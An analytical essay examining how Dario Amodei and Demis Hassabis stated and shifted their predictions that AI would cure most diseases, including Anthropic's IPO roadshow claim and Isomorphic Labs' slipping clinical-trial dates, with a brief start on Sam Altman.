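After publishing his 15,000-word essay in October 2024, Amodei repeated its forecast at conferences, on television and finally in a video for investors, where he had only a few sentences to explain it. He gradually dropped the essay's qualifications, but other people began dropping them before he did. In the month the essay came out, Smallbiztechnology's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's bold AI predictions* (2024) said he had predicted that AI would help eliminate most cancers "in the next 7-12 years". Amodei had given that period only for his aggressive timeline, in which powerful AI arrived as early as 2026.

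### From Davos to the essay on risk

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Amodei said that AI could bring 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, and again raised the possibility of a doubled lifespan. He expected AI to be better than people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, which would put the medical results between 2031 and 2037. Data Phoenix covered the briefing in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Predicts AI-Driven Biology Revolution by 2030*, a headline that gives a date one year before the start of that range.

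In November 2025 he explained the compressed 21st century on *60 Minutes*, a CBS news programme. According to a Chinese article, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言* (2026), he said that if AI could work alongside the best scientists, medicine might advance ten times as fast and make a century of progress in five to ten years. He said AI might then help find cures for most cancers, prevent Alzheimer's and double the human lifespan. All of this is in the essay, and he kept its distinction between cancers, which he hoped to cure, and Alzheimer's, which he hoped to prevent.

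His next long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, came out in January 2026 and was mostly about danger. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) called it a warning about imminent risks. The essay presents biology as a source of both hope and danger, since an AI able to cure diseases might also help someone make a biological weapon. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* reported that Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be two years away. If it arrived in early 2028 and the medical results took another five to ten years, they would come between 2033 and 2038, about two years later than on the aggressive timeline of 2024.

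In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI had made gains in biology similar to its gains in programming, where models had gone in four years from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He was describing the models' abilities, which can improve a great deal before any patient benefits, as he said himself two months later.

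### "Actually curing cancer"

On 15 August 2026 Amodei posted on X about why the public distrusts AI companies. He thought the most accurate criticism of them, Anthropic included, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises". He wrote that telling people AI will cure cancer had become "more a cliché than it is inspiring", and that most people found it deceptive. He did not think better marketing would help, and wrote that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer". He hoped that Anthropic's work in biology would produce incredible results in the coming years, with some early signs within months.

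*Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026) discussed the post alongside a Pew Research Center survey. Half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Amodei denied that his own warnings had caused the concern and blamed a decades-old distrust of corporations.

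In one reply, an OpenAI employee pointed out that drug companies regularly produce medical advances and are still among the least trusted businesses. She wrote that people would also judge AI companies on prices, access, lobbying and who ends up with the power. This is a serious problem for Amodei's argument. An AI company that cured a cancer would have proved that its technology works, but it would then own an expensive drug, and the public already has strong feelings about companies that own expensive drugs.

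The post was also awkwardly timed. Anthropic (2026) had announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public. US securities rules limit what a company may say before such a sale. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, noted that Anthropic was in this "quiet period" when its chief executive made a rare appearance on X. *Is Anthropic Making Money?* (DeLong, 2026) reposts part of Marcus's article. However, the post admitted that the industry has not kept its promises, which seems unlikely to help sell shares.

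The forecast reappeared within two weeks. The News International's *Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (2026) reported on 28 August that Amodei thought AI could help cure most human diseases within the next five to ten years. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reported much the same on 23 September, and the Chinese article attributes the September statement to a personal essay. These paraphrases don't quite agree. Mion's headline has "most major diseases" and the summary has "most diseases", which could mean a few dozen conditions or several thousand.

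In these reports, the five to ten years seem to run from the day Amodei made the statement, no longer from the arrival of powerful AI. Reporters had left out that condition before, so Amodei may not have changed his prediction. Five to ten years from September 2026 is 2031 to 2036, the same window he gave in 2024 for the aggressive case.

### The investor video and the Nasdaq speech

Anthropic filed the public version of its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. It came with a letter from the seven founders. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes the letter at length. The founders believed that AI would greatly speed up biology and medicine, "potentially curing diseases that have plagued humanity for millennia". They listed cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and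 the major infectious diseases, but not mental illness, and gave no date. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so companies and their lawyers word it carefully.

Two weeks later Amodei was much less guarded. On 10 November Anthropic began marketing the shares with a "roadshow" video, a recorded presentation for possible investors. It ran for about 42 minutes, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026), and nearly all the attention went to one sentence. Amodei said of cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness that "these will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade".

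It is unclear what would count as a relic. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) took him to mean that the four would no longer be major unsolved medical problems. On that mild reading, HIV in rich countries might already qualify. A post on X with more than two million views made the stronger claim that the four diseases "will be cured in less than 10 years". Several of Amodei's critics were responding to that post, so some of the anger was about a paraphrase. He had not used the word "cured" in the original sentence.

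The paraphrase was reasonably fair, though. If a disease is a relic, almost nobody has it, which is more than a cure alone would achieve. In the 2024 essay, Amodei had predicted only the prevention of Alzheimer's. Even if a perfect preventive drug arrived in 2031, many people who were already ill by then would still have Alzheimer's in 2036, so the disease would not yet be a relic.

Amodei's claim about heart disease, the world's leading cause of death, grew the most. In the essay he had predicted only better treatment, but in the video he predicted that it would disappear on the same schedule as the other three diseases. He no longer made exceptions for rare cancers and some mental conditions, and he used one phrase for all four diseases.

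Amodei still hedged somewhat, saying "I think" and promising an "age of miracles" only "if we do this right". According to *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026), he tied the promise to safety, arguing that the company that gets the risks right will have "the license to operate that society ...". The promise now depended on how AI companies behave, whereas in the essay it had depended on a certain kind of AI existing first.

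Nine days later, on 19 November, Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange, and Amodei returned to the position in his essay. Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* (2026) reports him saying that sufficiently powerful AI, working with people, could fit a century of progress into a decade. "At this point, all we have are early results," he said, adding that experiments and clinical trials "will still take time", although AI could speed them up substantially. He offered modest evidence that researchers in fields such as protein folding and cancer genetics were finding that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, let them do some of their work in a fraction of the time it had taken a few years earlier.

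### The same deadline with fewer conditions

The table compares the dates. Where Amodei gave no calendar years, the last column adds his period to the starting point he used.

| When | Start of the period | Length | Implied dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, essay | Arrival of powerful AI, in 2026 at the earliest | 5 to 10 years | 2031 to 2036, or later |
| January 2025, Davos | AI better than people at almost everything, in 2026 or 2027 | 5 to 10 years | 2031 to 2037 |
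| November 2025, *60 Minutes* | AI working alongside the best scientists | 5 to 10 years | None |
| January 2026, essay on risk | Powerful AI, perhaps two years away | 5 to 10 years, if the 2024 estimate still held | 2033 to 2038 |
| August and September 2026 | Apparently the date of the statement | 5 to 10 years | 2031 to 2036 |
| 10 November 2026, investor video | Date of the video | Less than 10 years | Before November 2036 |
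| 19 November 2026, Nasdaq | Sufficiently powerful AI | 10 years | None |

Amodei has let his deadline come closer, whereas people who predict great breakthroughs often keep them ten years away as time passes. The outer limit of his aggressive timeline was 12 years away in October 2024 and a little under 10 in November 2026. Anyone will be able to check the prediction in ten years.

Amodei sounds more certain about 2036 in the video than in the essay. In the essay, 2036 was the slow end of the fastest scenario he was willing to discuss, but by the video it was the date by which he expected his prediction to come true.

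He could justify dropping the condition if he believed that powerful AI had arrived or was about to. His January estimate put its arrival in early 2028. That would leave nearly nine years before the video's deadline, within the five to ten that he thought the work would need. The video and the essay are therefore consistent if powerful AI arrives on that schedule. But if it arrived after November 2031, even the essay's fastest case, five years, would miss the deadline. Investors who heard only the video would not have known about that risk. The Nasdaq speech suggests that Amodei still thought powerful AI was yet to come.

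The deadline also depends on how fast clinical trials can run. The median time from the first human trial to approval is ten years, so most drugs that reach patients by 2036 would have to be in trials already. Doctors and drug makers pointed this out within hours of the video's release.

### The comparison with Theranos

Others thought the video was simply a sales pitch. Marcus had already objected to the share sale on financial grounds on the morning of 10 November, before the video appeared. In *Just say no to Anthropic's IPO* (Marcus, 2026), he criticised the company for wanting a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion when it had never made a profit, except possibly in one unusual quarter, and had nearly $900 billion in future liabilities. Two days later, in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026), he wrote that the video's promises "would have made Elizabeth Holmes blush".

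Holmes founded Theranos, a company that was supposed to run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Its machines could not do it, and in 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors. Marcus collected posts from others who had also thought of Holmes. The virologist Angela Rasmussen jokingly offered to test for every disease on earth with one drop of blood. The journalist Charlotte Alter asked why, if Holmes and Amodei both said "can" when they meant that something might be possible one day, only one of them is a fraud.

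Holmes led investors to believe that a working machine already existed, and they could have found out that it didn't if she had let them look. Amodei was predicting the next ten years, and nobody can yet show that he is wrong. He had also said publicly, three months before the video, that AI companies had not delivered, and he said at the Nasdaq that the results so far were early. Holmes made no such admissions while she was raising money. A forecast can still mislead if the person making it doesn't believe it or keeps quiet about good reasons for doubt, but Marcus presents nothing to show that Amodei disbelieves his own forecast. The comparison is more useful as a warning about how easily investors fall for medical promises than as an accusation.

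A more modest version of the charge doesn't require any dishonesty. Rami Elghandour, a biotech executive, said that using such claims to sell shares reeked "of desperation". *At Anthropic's $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father* (Singh, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold 980 million shares for $81.34 billion, at $83 each, above the range of $70 to $78 that it had given investors. The price valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion. Probably very little of this was due to one sentence about cancer, though nobody can say how much. But Anthropic has barely been profitable, so buyers are paying for its future, and its chief executive has a strong incentive to describe that future as bright and near.

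The founders acknowledged in their letter that bringing out the good effects of AI and guarding against the bad is "to some degree in tension with the natural incentives" of a for-profit company. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* (2026), published the day after trading began, described curing disease as Anthropic's plan for growth.

In August, Amodei had said that talk of AI curing cancer struck most people as deceptive, and that only results would persuade them. AI had still not cured any cancer by November, when he was telling investors that all cancer would be gone within the decade.

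### Why he might mean it

The best evidence for Amodei's sincerity is that he forecast a "compressed 21st century" long before the share sale. The essay appeared 20 months before the draft prospectus. He repeated its main claim at Davos in January 2025 and on television that November, a month before Fortune published *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (2025).

This defence has two weaknesses. Anthropic was raising billions from private investors during those years, so optimism had financial value throughout. The early statements also show only that he believed the early version of the claim. He made his boldest claim, which included heart disease and mental illness and omitted the condition, in a video made to sell shares, and the caveats returned once Anthropic had set the price. That sequence fits a salesman, but it also fits someone who speaks loosely on camera and more carefully in a prepared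 speech, and investors always had the founders' "potentially" in writing.

Amodei also has a personal reason to care about the speed of medical progress. At the Nasdaq, he told the story of his father, Riccardo, who died of a disease that soon became far more treatable. Singh reports that the chance of a cure rose to roughly 95% within a few years of Riccardo's death. Amodei had put the gap at three or four years in an earlier podcast. He trained as a biophysicist well before he had a commercial reason to promote AI.

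The story explains his impatience better than it supports his forecast. Researchers made that advance at medicine's ordinary pace, without today's AI. They would have had to finish only a few years sooner to save Riccardo Amodei, which would not have required working ten times as fast. Even a fairly small acceleration would spare many families the same loss, and that is a good argument for using AI in medicine whether or not cancer has been eliminated by 2036.

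### Anthropic's own drug research

Anthropic has also begun spending money on the problem. In October 2025 it launched Claude for Life Sciences, a version of its AI for tasks such as reviewing literature, analysing data and drafting documents for regulators. Cone (2025), in *Anthropic launches Claude Life Sciences for research using AI*, called this the company's first formal entry into the field. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, whom Anthropic had hired a few months earlier to lead the work, called the launch a "threshold moment" and said the company had decided to invest heavily.

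Anthropic was then selling software to other people's laboratories, but in 2026 it started to build its own. SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026) reported from a conference where Kauderer-Abrams spoke about the plans. A wet lab is one where people handle cells and chemicals rather than data. According to a Korean report, 박 (2026), *앤트로픽 CEO "암·알츠하이머 10년내 과거 유물 될 것"*, a company representative told Business Insider that Anthropic had opened a laboratory in San Francisco to explore how AI can support basic biology. This fits the argument in Amodei's essay that AI should run experiments as well as analyse them.

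Anthropic has also bought several biotech start-ups. It paid just over $400 million in shares for Coefficient Bio. Two former members of a computational drug-discovery group at Genentech had founded the firm in September 2025, and OncoDaily's *Anthropic's $400M Bold Bet on Coefficient Bio Signals a Critical Shift* notes that it was barely eight months old. At that price, Anthropic was presumably paying more for the people than for any drug. It has also hired John Jumper, Hassabis's former colleague on AlphaFold.

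On 30 June 2026 Anthropic released a research application that combines the software biologists use most and keeps a record that others can audit. The company's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) calls it the largest expansion of the effort since the previous autumn. In October the company wrote in a blog post that it had started its own drug discovery, in addition to selling tools to companies that look for medicines.

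Those programmes target diseases that large drug makers consider unprofitable, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs to tackle diseases*. This is some evidence against the idea that Anthropic only wants the money. The diseases are also rather different from those listed in the video. Drug makers already spend heavily on cancer and heart disease because a successful drug earns billions, whereas the diseases they neglect tend to be rare, or common only among the poor. Success could bring treatments to people who have none, and would count towards curing most diseases by number, but it would do little about the four that Amodei told investors would disappear.

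The sums are also small relative to the goal. The Decoder puts the big drug companies' research spending at $150 to $200 billion a year. If Anthropic spent everything it raised in November on medicine, which it has no plans to do, it would match about six months of that spending. Amodei would answer that AI makes research labour cheap. Laboratory animals and trial sites would still cost money.

All this activity is good evidence that Anthropic takes medicine seriously, but weak evidence about the date. A company that expected AI to end most disease by 2060 would open the same laboratory, buy the same start-ups and hire the same people, because it could make plenty of money and do plenty of good before then.

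In their most concrete claim about saving time, Anthropic's founders told investors that the company's technology can cut the writing of clinical trial reports "from months to minutes". If so, the technology could shorten the idle time between trials, but not the trials themselves.

Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that most recent discoveries made with AI have been in areas where people can check the answer fairly quickly. Its main example is mathematics, where AI agents were solving several of Paul Erdős's old problems every month. A computer can check a formal proof in minutes, whereas a new drug needs years of trials.

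## Demis Hassabis: the end of disease "within reach", and Isomorphic Labs

Demis Hassabis is the only head of an AI company to have won a Nobel Prize for solving a problem in biology with AI, and his prediction about disease grew out of that work. He has never set out his argument in an essay, as Amodei did, so readers have to piece it together from interviews. He also runs a drug company, Isomorphic Labs, and one of the dates he has publicly given for its first drugs to reach human trials has already passed.

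### The exchange on *60 Minutes*

Hassabis made the prediction in an interview with the correspondent Scott Pelley that CBS broadcast in April 2025. After describing how AI might shorten drug design, he said that "one day maybe we can cure all disease with the help of AI" (VentureBeat, 2025). Pelley asked if he meant the end of disease. "I think that's within reach," Hassabis replied. "Maybe within the next decade or so, I don't see why not."

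Pelley introduced the phrase "the end of disease", and Hassabis accepted it and put a date on it. A moment earlier, Hassabis had said only "one day". He qualified the date with "maybe" and "or so", and said he didn't see why it shouldn't happen, which is not quite a prediction that it will.

Other outlets kept the ten-year timeline but dropped most of the hedging. CBS's own headline, which survives in a Lifeboat Foundation repost, used the fairly careful wording that AI "could end disease". Two days after the broadcast, Business Today published *AI could eradicate all disease in just 10 years* (2025). Fanatical Futurist (2025) wrote that AI "will be the end of all diseases", under a headline that gave the date as 2035. By the following summer, Nickson (2026), in *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything*, introduced Hassabis as someone who believed AI could help cure every disease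 on earth within a decade, even "diseases we haven't discovered yet".

Nickson also put the ten-year claim directly to Hassabis, in a question about whether chatbots distract from medicine. Hassabis answered the part about chatbots and didn't withdraw the claim, but his silence in a thirteen-minute interview is only weak evidence that he stands by it.

The wording changed too. Hassabis had said "cure", Pelley asked about an end, and Business Today wrote "eradicate", which is much harder than curing. Isomorphic's stated mission is to "solve" all disease. In a Fortune interview, *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), the magazine's editor pointed out that Hassabis says "solve" and not "cure". Hassabis talked about AlphaFold in reply and didn't explain the difference.

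He was more cautious about AI itself in the same *60 Minutes* interview. According to CBS News, he said AI systems still could not come up with "a new hypothesis that has not been thought of before". Around the start of 2025, he had told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that this ability was one of his benchmarks for AGI. He asked whether a machine that could play Go like a champion could also have invented the game, or arrived at relativity from what Einstein knew. Analytics India Magazine reported that he thought AI might be posing its own scientific problems in five to ten years.

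Hassabis was describing AI systems as they were in April 2025, and they have improved a great deal since. Still, the two forecasts are somewhat hard to reconcile. Designing a molecule for a known target requires no new hypothesis, but working out why Alzheimer's disease starts probably does. If AI learned to form such hypotheses between 2030 and 2035, and disease ended around 2035, researchers would have at most about five years to test them and the resulting drugs.

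### From Go to proteins, and from proteins to drugs

In a conversation at Stanford University in June 2026, Hassabis gave a full account of how he came to AlphaFold (transcript in McDowell, 2026). His account starts with Go, a board game with more possible positions than the universe has atoms, too many for any computer to check. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned which moves were worth considering and searched only among those.

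Protein folding looked to Hassabis like the same kind of problem. A chain of amino acids could in principle fold into an even larger number of shapes, yet in the body it settles into the right one within milliseconds. Since the chain gets there without trying every shape, he thought a machine might learn to find the answer without trying them all either. He started AlphaFold as soon as the team got back from the match in Seoul. The finished system needed only seconds per protein, and Hassabis says its 200 million predictions would otherwise have taken "a billion years of PhD time", or five years each.

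He then treats drug design as another search problem. About 10⁶⁰ molecules could in theory serve as small-molecule drugs, according to 新智元's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷* (2026), while drug companies' screening robots test between 100,000 and a billion. If AI can learn which molecules are worth testing, as AlphaGo learned which moves were worth considering, drug design might take months or weeks instead of years. Hassabis admitted on *60 Minutes* that this "sounds incredible today, but that's also what people used to think about protein structures".

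The next step is to replace experiments. Hassabis told Fortune that searching by computer is "hundreds, thousands of times more efficient" than searching in a wet lab, and that researchers should save the lab for checking the answer. He has long wanted to build a simulated cell, which could show chemists what a molecule does to thousands of interacting proteins before they make it, and let them skip some of the experiments that now take weeks. As McCarty argued against Amodei, nobody yet has good enough measurements of real cells to build such a simulation.

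Hassabis acknowledges that human trials will still be necessary. He told Fortune that "eventually you have to test it in trials", and told Nickson that nobody should simply trust what a model predicts about a drug. But he has been inconsistent about how much of a drug's development time the search for the right molecule takes. On *60 Minutes*, he said that designing a drug takes ten years. Nine months later, he told Fortune that ten years was the average for the whole process, from understanding a target to having a drug ready for the market. He told Nickson that the search "takes all the time, and a lot of the cost".

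Only the Fortune version is close to the industry's figures, and it is still optimistic because IQVIA's ten years cover only human trials and approval. Nickson, who is not a sceptic, told viewers that if AI cuts the search to weeks and testing still takes ten years, "that's still ten years to a cure".

### No protein database for patients

AlphaFold's designers had two advantages. They could check a predicted protein shape against the real one, atom by atom. They also had fresh test cases from CASP, a regular contest that since 1994 had asked teams to predict shapes that laboratories had worked out but not yet published.

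They also had data. Over about 50 years, structural biologists had deposited some 150,000 protein shapes in a public database, with the same kind of information recorded in the same format for each. Hassabis rightly calls this a very small amount for machine learning. It covered less than one in a thousand of the proteins whose shapes AlphaFold later predicted.

Part of drug design has the same advantages. Questions about whether, where and how tightly a molecule sticks to a protein have definite answers, and a laboratory can check a prediction in days or weeks. The protein database also includes many structures with a small molecule attached. There is no obvious reason for Hassabis's comparison to fail in this part of drug design, and Isomorphic's results suggest that it mostly holds.

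The approach that worked for predicting protein structures breaks down when the question is whether a drug helps a sick person. There is no single score to aim for, because a cancer trial may measure months of survival while a depression trial uses a questionnaire. Data are also scarce. The FDA has approved about 2,000 active ingredients in its history, and adding every drug that failed in trials would still give a small, messy dataset. Each entry took years and often hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. Companies keep many of the details private, and patients, unlike copies of a protein, differ in age, genes and other illnesses.

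Hassabis could answer that experts said much the same about proteins. He recalls that most people thought AlphaFold was at least 10 or 20 years away because there was too little data, and they were wrong. That is a good reason to hesitate before declaring a problem out of reach for lack of data. But every protein folds according to the same physics, so AlphaFold learned something about all the others from 150,000 examples. It is much less obvious that a model could learn anything about schizophrenia from a thousand cancer trials.

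The best reason for hope is probably genetic data from large populations, which show what happens to people born with a more or less active version of a protein. Drugs with this kind of support are two to three times as likely to succeed as drugs without it. AlphaFold never used such data about whole human beings.

In a blog post on AI drug design, Dubach calls it "plausible but unproven" that better knowledge of protein structures will lead to better predictions of which drugs work. That seems right, since a molecule that fits the wrong target perfectly will still fail in phase 2. Hassabis himself told Fortune that knowing a protein's structure is "only one small part" of the process.

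### AGI came closer, but the end of disease did not

Hassabis has talked about AGI far more often than about the end of disease. Fortune (2023) reported that in May 2023 he expected "very capable, very general systems in the next few years". Since then he has usually given numerical forecasts for AGI. The table lists them alongside what he was saying about medicine at the time.

| When | His estimate for AGI | Implied arrival | What he said about medicine |
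|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2025 | 3 to 5 years | 2028 to 2030 | Drug discovery will shrink from a decade or more to "weeks or months" |
| April 2025 | 5 to 10 years | 2030 to 2035 | End of disease "maybe within the next decade or so", or about 2035 |
| January 2026 | None in the same answer | None | A "new golden era of discovery" in 10 to 15 years, or 2036 to 2041 |
| April 2026 | "Very good chance" within 5 years | By 2031 | No date |
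| May 2026 | About 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 | Left the ten-year claim about disease undisputed |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | 2028 to 2029 | People may feel the benefits first in their health; no date |

The October estimate comes from an interview with the Wall Street Journal. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”* (2026) calls it his most urgent yet and quotes him as saying he keeps moving his expected date closer. His estimate fell from 5–10 years to 2–3 years in eighteen months, which is a large change even after allowing for the time that passed. But the April 2025 estimate was unusually cautious for him, since he had told Kantrowitz 3–5 years a few months earlier.

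He also seems to have meant different things by these numbers. In June 2025 he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within five to ten years, which is a different forecast from saying it will arrive within ten years. Wilkins (2025) reported the estimate with some derision in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*. When the podcaster Harry Stebbings asked in spring 2026 whether AGI was closer than he had thought, Hassabis said "not really", according to a transcript on Versolexis. The change between spring and October may therefore be the only real one.

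His date for the end of disease did not move with his date for AGI. He never said in 2026 that disease would end by 2030 or 2033. The closest he came to a new date was telling Fortune (2026) that a "golden era" would begin in 10 to 15 years, around 2036 at the earliest. He was talking about science in general, including space travel, so this later date doesn't replace his earlier one for disease.

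One explanation is that Hassabis never tied his forecast for curing disease to AGI. Amodei counts his five to ten years from the arrival of powerful AI. Hassabis based "the next decade or so" on AlphaFold and drug design, which depend on specialised systems and not on AGI. AGI would help, but getting it earlier need not bring an earlier cure. Leaving the date unchanged would also make sense if human trials limit how quickly cures can arrive, though he has not given that as a reason.

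At Stanford, Hassabis said AGI could have "10 times the impact of the Industrial Revolution", and that this impact could come ten times faster. 澎湃新闻 reported that he described this as a century of change in ten years. That resembles Amodei's compressed 21st century, but Hassabis means the whole economy and society, while Amodei mainly means biology. If AGI arrives in 2028 or 2029 and the upheaval lasts a decade, it will end around 2039. That is a few years after the date Hassabis gave Pelley, and within the 10 to 15 years he gave Fortune. He has probably never made this calculation himself, and his phrase is too vague to hold him to the result.

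### What Isomorphic Labs has built

Alphabet, Google's parent company, set up Isomorphic in 2021 to use AlphaFold to make drugs. The company designs molecules for large drug makers and also runs its own programmes, mainly in cancer and immune diseases. It intends to license its own drugs to others after early trials, according to Nolan (2025), in *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to ‘solve all diseases’ with AI*. Someone else would then run the long phase 3 trials.

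In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs described its main tool, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), and said it more than doubled the accuracy of AlphaFold 3 on a hard test. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, was the first version to predict how proteins fit together with small molecules. The test measured how well each system predicted where a small molecule would sit on a protein, using structures as different as possible from the training data. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) reports that IsoDDE got about half of the hardest cases right and AlphaFold 3 about a quarter. The gap was smaller on more familiar structures.

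Getting half right is impressive for this kind of case, and these cases matter most because a drug for an untreated disease will often act on a protein that few people have studied. The engine is still wrong about half the time in these cases, but chemists can tolerate that because they test the molecules anyway and a wrong guess does little harm. The engine also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind, and it can find "cryptic" pockets, which are places where a drug could attach to a protein but which are hidden when the protein is on its own. These are all predictions about molecules, and the report's benchmarks do not test whether the drugs would work in people.

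Max Jaderberg, the company's president, published a review of its first five years in the autumn of 2026. 新智元, a Chinese outlet that greeted it as an "iPhone moment" for the drug industry, wrote that the engine had cut the search through 10⁶⁰ molecules from years to days. The engine can't have checked them all, because a computer that checked a trillion molecules a second would need about 10⁴⁰ years. Like AlphaGo, it must rule out nearly all the possibilities without examining them, and its value depends on whether it rules out the right ones. Jaderberg said that laboratory tests had confirmed the quality of its molecules.

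In 2024 Eli Lilly paid Isomorphic $45 million upfront and Novartis paid $37.5 million, with more to follow if projects reach agreed milestones. Novartis expanded its deal a year later, and Johnson & Johnson signed one in January 2026. On 19 November 2026 Merck, known as MSD outside North America, joined them to look for small-molecule cancer drugs. AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026) notes that Merck will contribute curated data and take charge of developing and selling any drug. The data may matter as much to Isomorphic as the money, because old drug makers own records that no public database contains.

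Investors have put in even more: $600 million in spring 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion on 17 November 2026, for a total of $7.7 billion. The last round valued the company at an estimated $50 billion, according to pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026), which also noted that Isomorphic had yet to put a drug into clinical trials.

Hassabis told Bloomberg that the money was for "a platform to do hundreds of drugs a year", as quoted by Dina (2026) in *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks*. Hundreds of approved drugs a year would be far more than the 79 that the industry launched in 2025, and roughly enough to treat most named diseases within a decade or two, so the ambition at least matches the promise.

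But "do" could mean design. At the industry's usual success rate, 300 drug candidates a year would yield about 20 approved drugs. To get 300 approvals, Isomorphic and its partners would have to start human trials of about 4,500 candidates a year, or fail far less often than everyone else. Colin Murdoch, Jaderberg's predecessor as president, told Nolan that the company hoped to reach "100% conviction" that a drug would work before its trials began. Nobody has come close to that so far, but if Isomorphic did, it would matter much more than fast design, for the reasons Scannell gives.

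### The first human trial

Isomorphic's trial dates are the easiest of Hassabis's predictions to check. He gave the first date at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, when he said he hoped some of the company's drugs would be in trials by the end of the year. "That's the plan", he added, according to Gulf News' *DeepMind expects clinical trials for AI-designed drugs this year* (2025). In July, Murdoch told Nolan that the company was hiring for trials and "getting very close".

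No trial had begun by the end of 2025. In Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that he expected the first trials by the end of 2026. Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026) reported this as a delay of a year. He was vaguer in an interview with Fortune at the same meeting, saying that some cancer drugs were in very early preclinical tests and that, if those went well, the company would "start going towards clinical trials" by the end of the year.

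Neither Hassabis nor the company has explained the delay in detail. Mugglehead's April 2026 article *AI-designed drugs near human trials as AlphaFold enters clinical phase* attributed it to the step from designing a drug in the laboratory to testing it in people, and reported that Jaderberg gave no firm date. In October, several candidates were going through the safety studies that regulators require before a first trial, according to 澎湃新闻. The company still planned to apply for permission and begin a trial before the end of the year.

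By 17 November, Hassabis sounded less definite about the plan. Dina reports that he declined to give Bloomberg an updated target, but said the company was on track with its submissions to regulators and would have more to announce in 2027. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced the new funding the same day and mentioned "positive preclinical results", but did not publish the data, name the first candidate or give a date. A week later, WATTBA's *Nobelprijswinnaar Hassabis wil met AI alle ziektes uitbannen* (2026) noted that the first test in people was still to come. The company had not announced one by early December.

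Isomorphic could still apply for permission in December and say that it had kept to its schedule, even if it did not give the drug to its first volunteer until 2027. In the United States, a company normally has to wait 30 days after applying in case the FDA objects. The first date has slipped, and the second probably will too, at least for the first dose.

A delay of a year or two is ordinary in drug development and is weak evidence about whether the drugs are any good. Isomorphic was building its tools while it looked for molecules, and it now has more than 20 programmes, up from 17 in January. Its slowness is a bigger problem for the claim about speed. Isomorphic is five years old, about the time drug makers traditionally need to produce a candidate, and has not started a human trial, whereas rivals that score lower on computer benchmarks, such as Insilico, already have. If the engine really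 designs a molecule in days, then nearly all of those years went on other work, such as choosing targets, making the molecules and testing them on cells and animals, which critics of Hassabis's prediction have always said were the slow parts.

If Isomorphic's first trial begins in early 2027 and proceeds at the median pace, the drug would reach patients in 2037, two years after the predicted end of disease. Some drugs are approved much faster, especially those for cancers with no other treatment, and one of Isomorphic's might be approved by the early 2030s. That would be an achievement, but several thousand diseases would still need cures.

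The trials will also test the AlphaFold comparison, though this will take years. If 20 of Isomorphic's candidates entered trials and did no better than the industry average, the likely number of approvals would be one or two, with about a one in four chance of none. If its methods doubled the success rate, the likely number would be two or three. With only 20 drugs, it would be hard to tell whether the methods had helped. Phase 2 results should give the first hint. For a drug that enters trials in 2027, they are likely to come around 2029 or 2030, by which time Hassabis expects to have AGI.

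## Sam Altman and OpenAI: from curing disease with more computing power to a first drug candidate

Sam Altman's background is in start-ups and investing, whereas Hassabis came to his prediction through work on proteins and Amodei came to his through laboratory work. When Altman explains why AI should cure diseases, he talks mostly about chips and electricity and very little about biology. He argues that more computing power makes AI more intelligent, and that more intelligent AI will make more discoveries, including cures. He does have a personal stake in medicine, having put $180 million of his own money into Retro Biosciences, a start-up that hopes to add ten healthy years to human life.

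### From a Senate hearing to the White House

In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee hearing on AI regulation that OpenAI was building tools that could one day help with problems such as climate change and curing cancer. He added that its current systems could not do this. He did not give a date or explain how a cure would come about.

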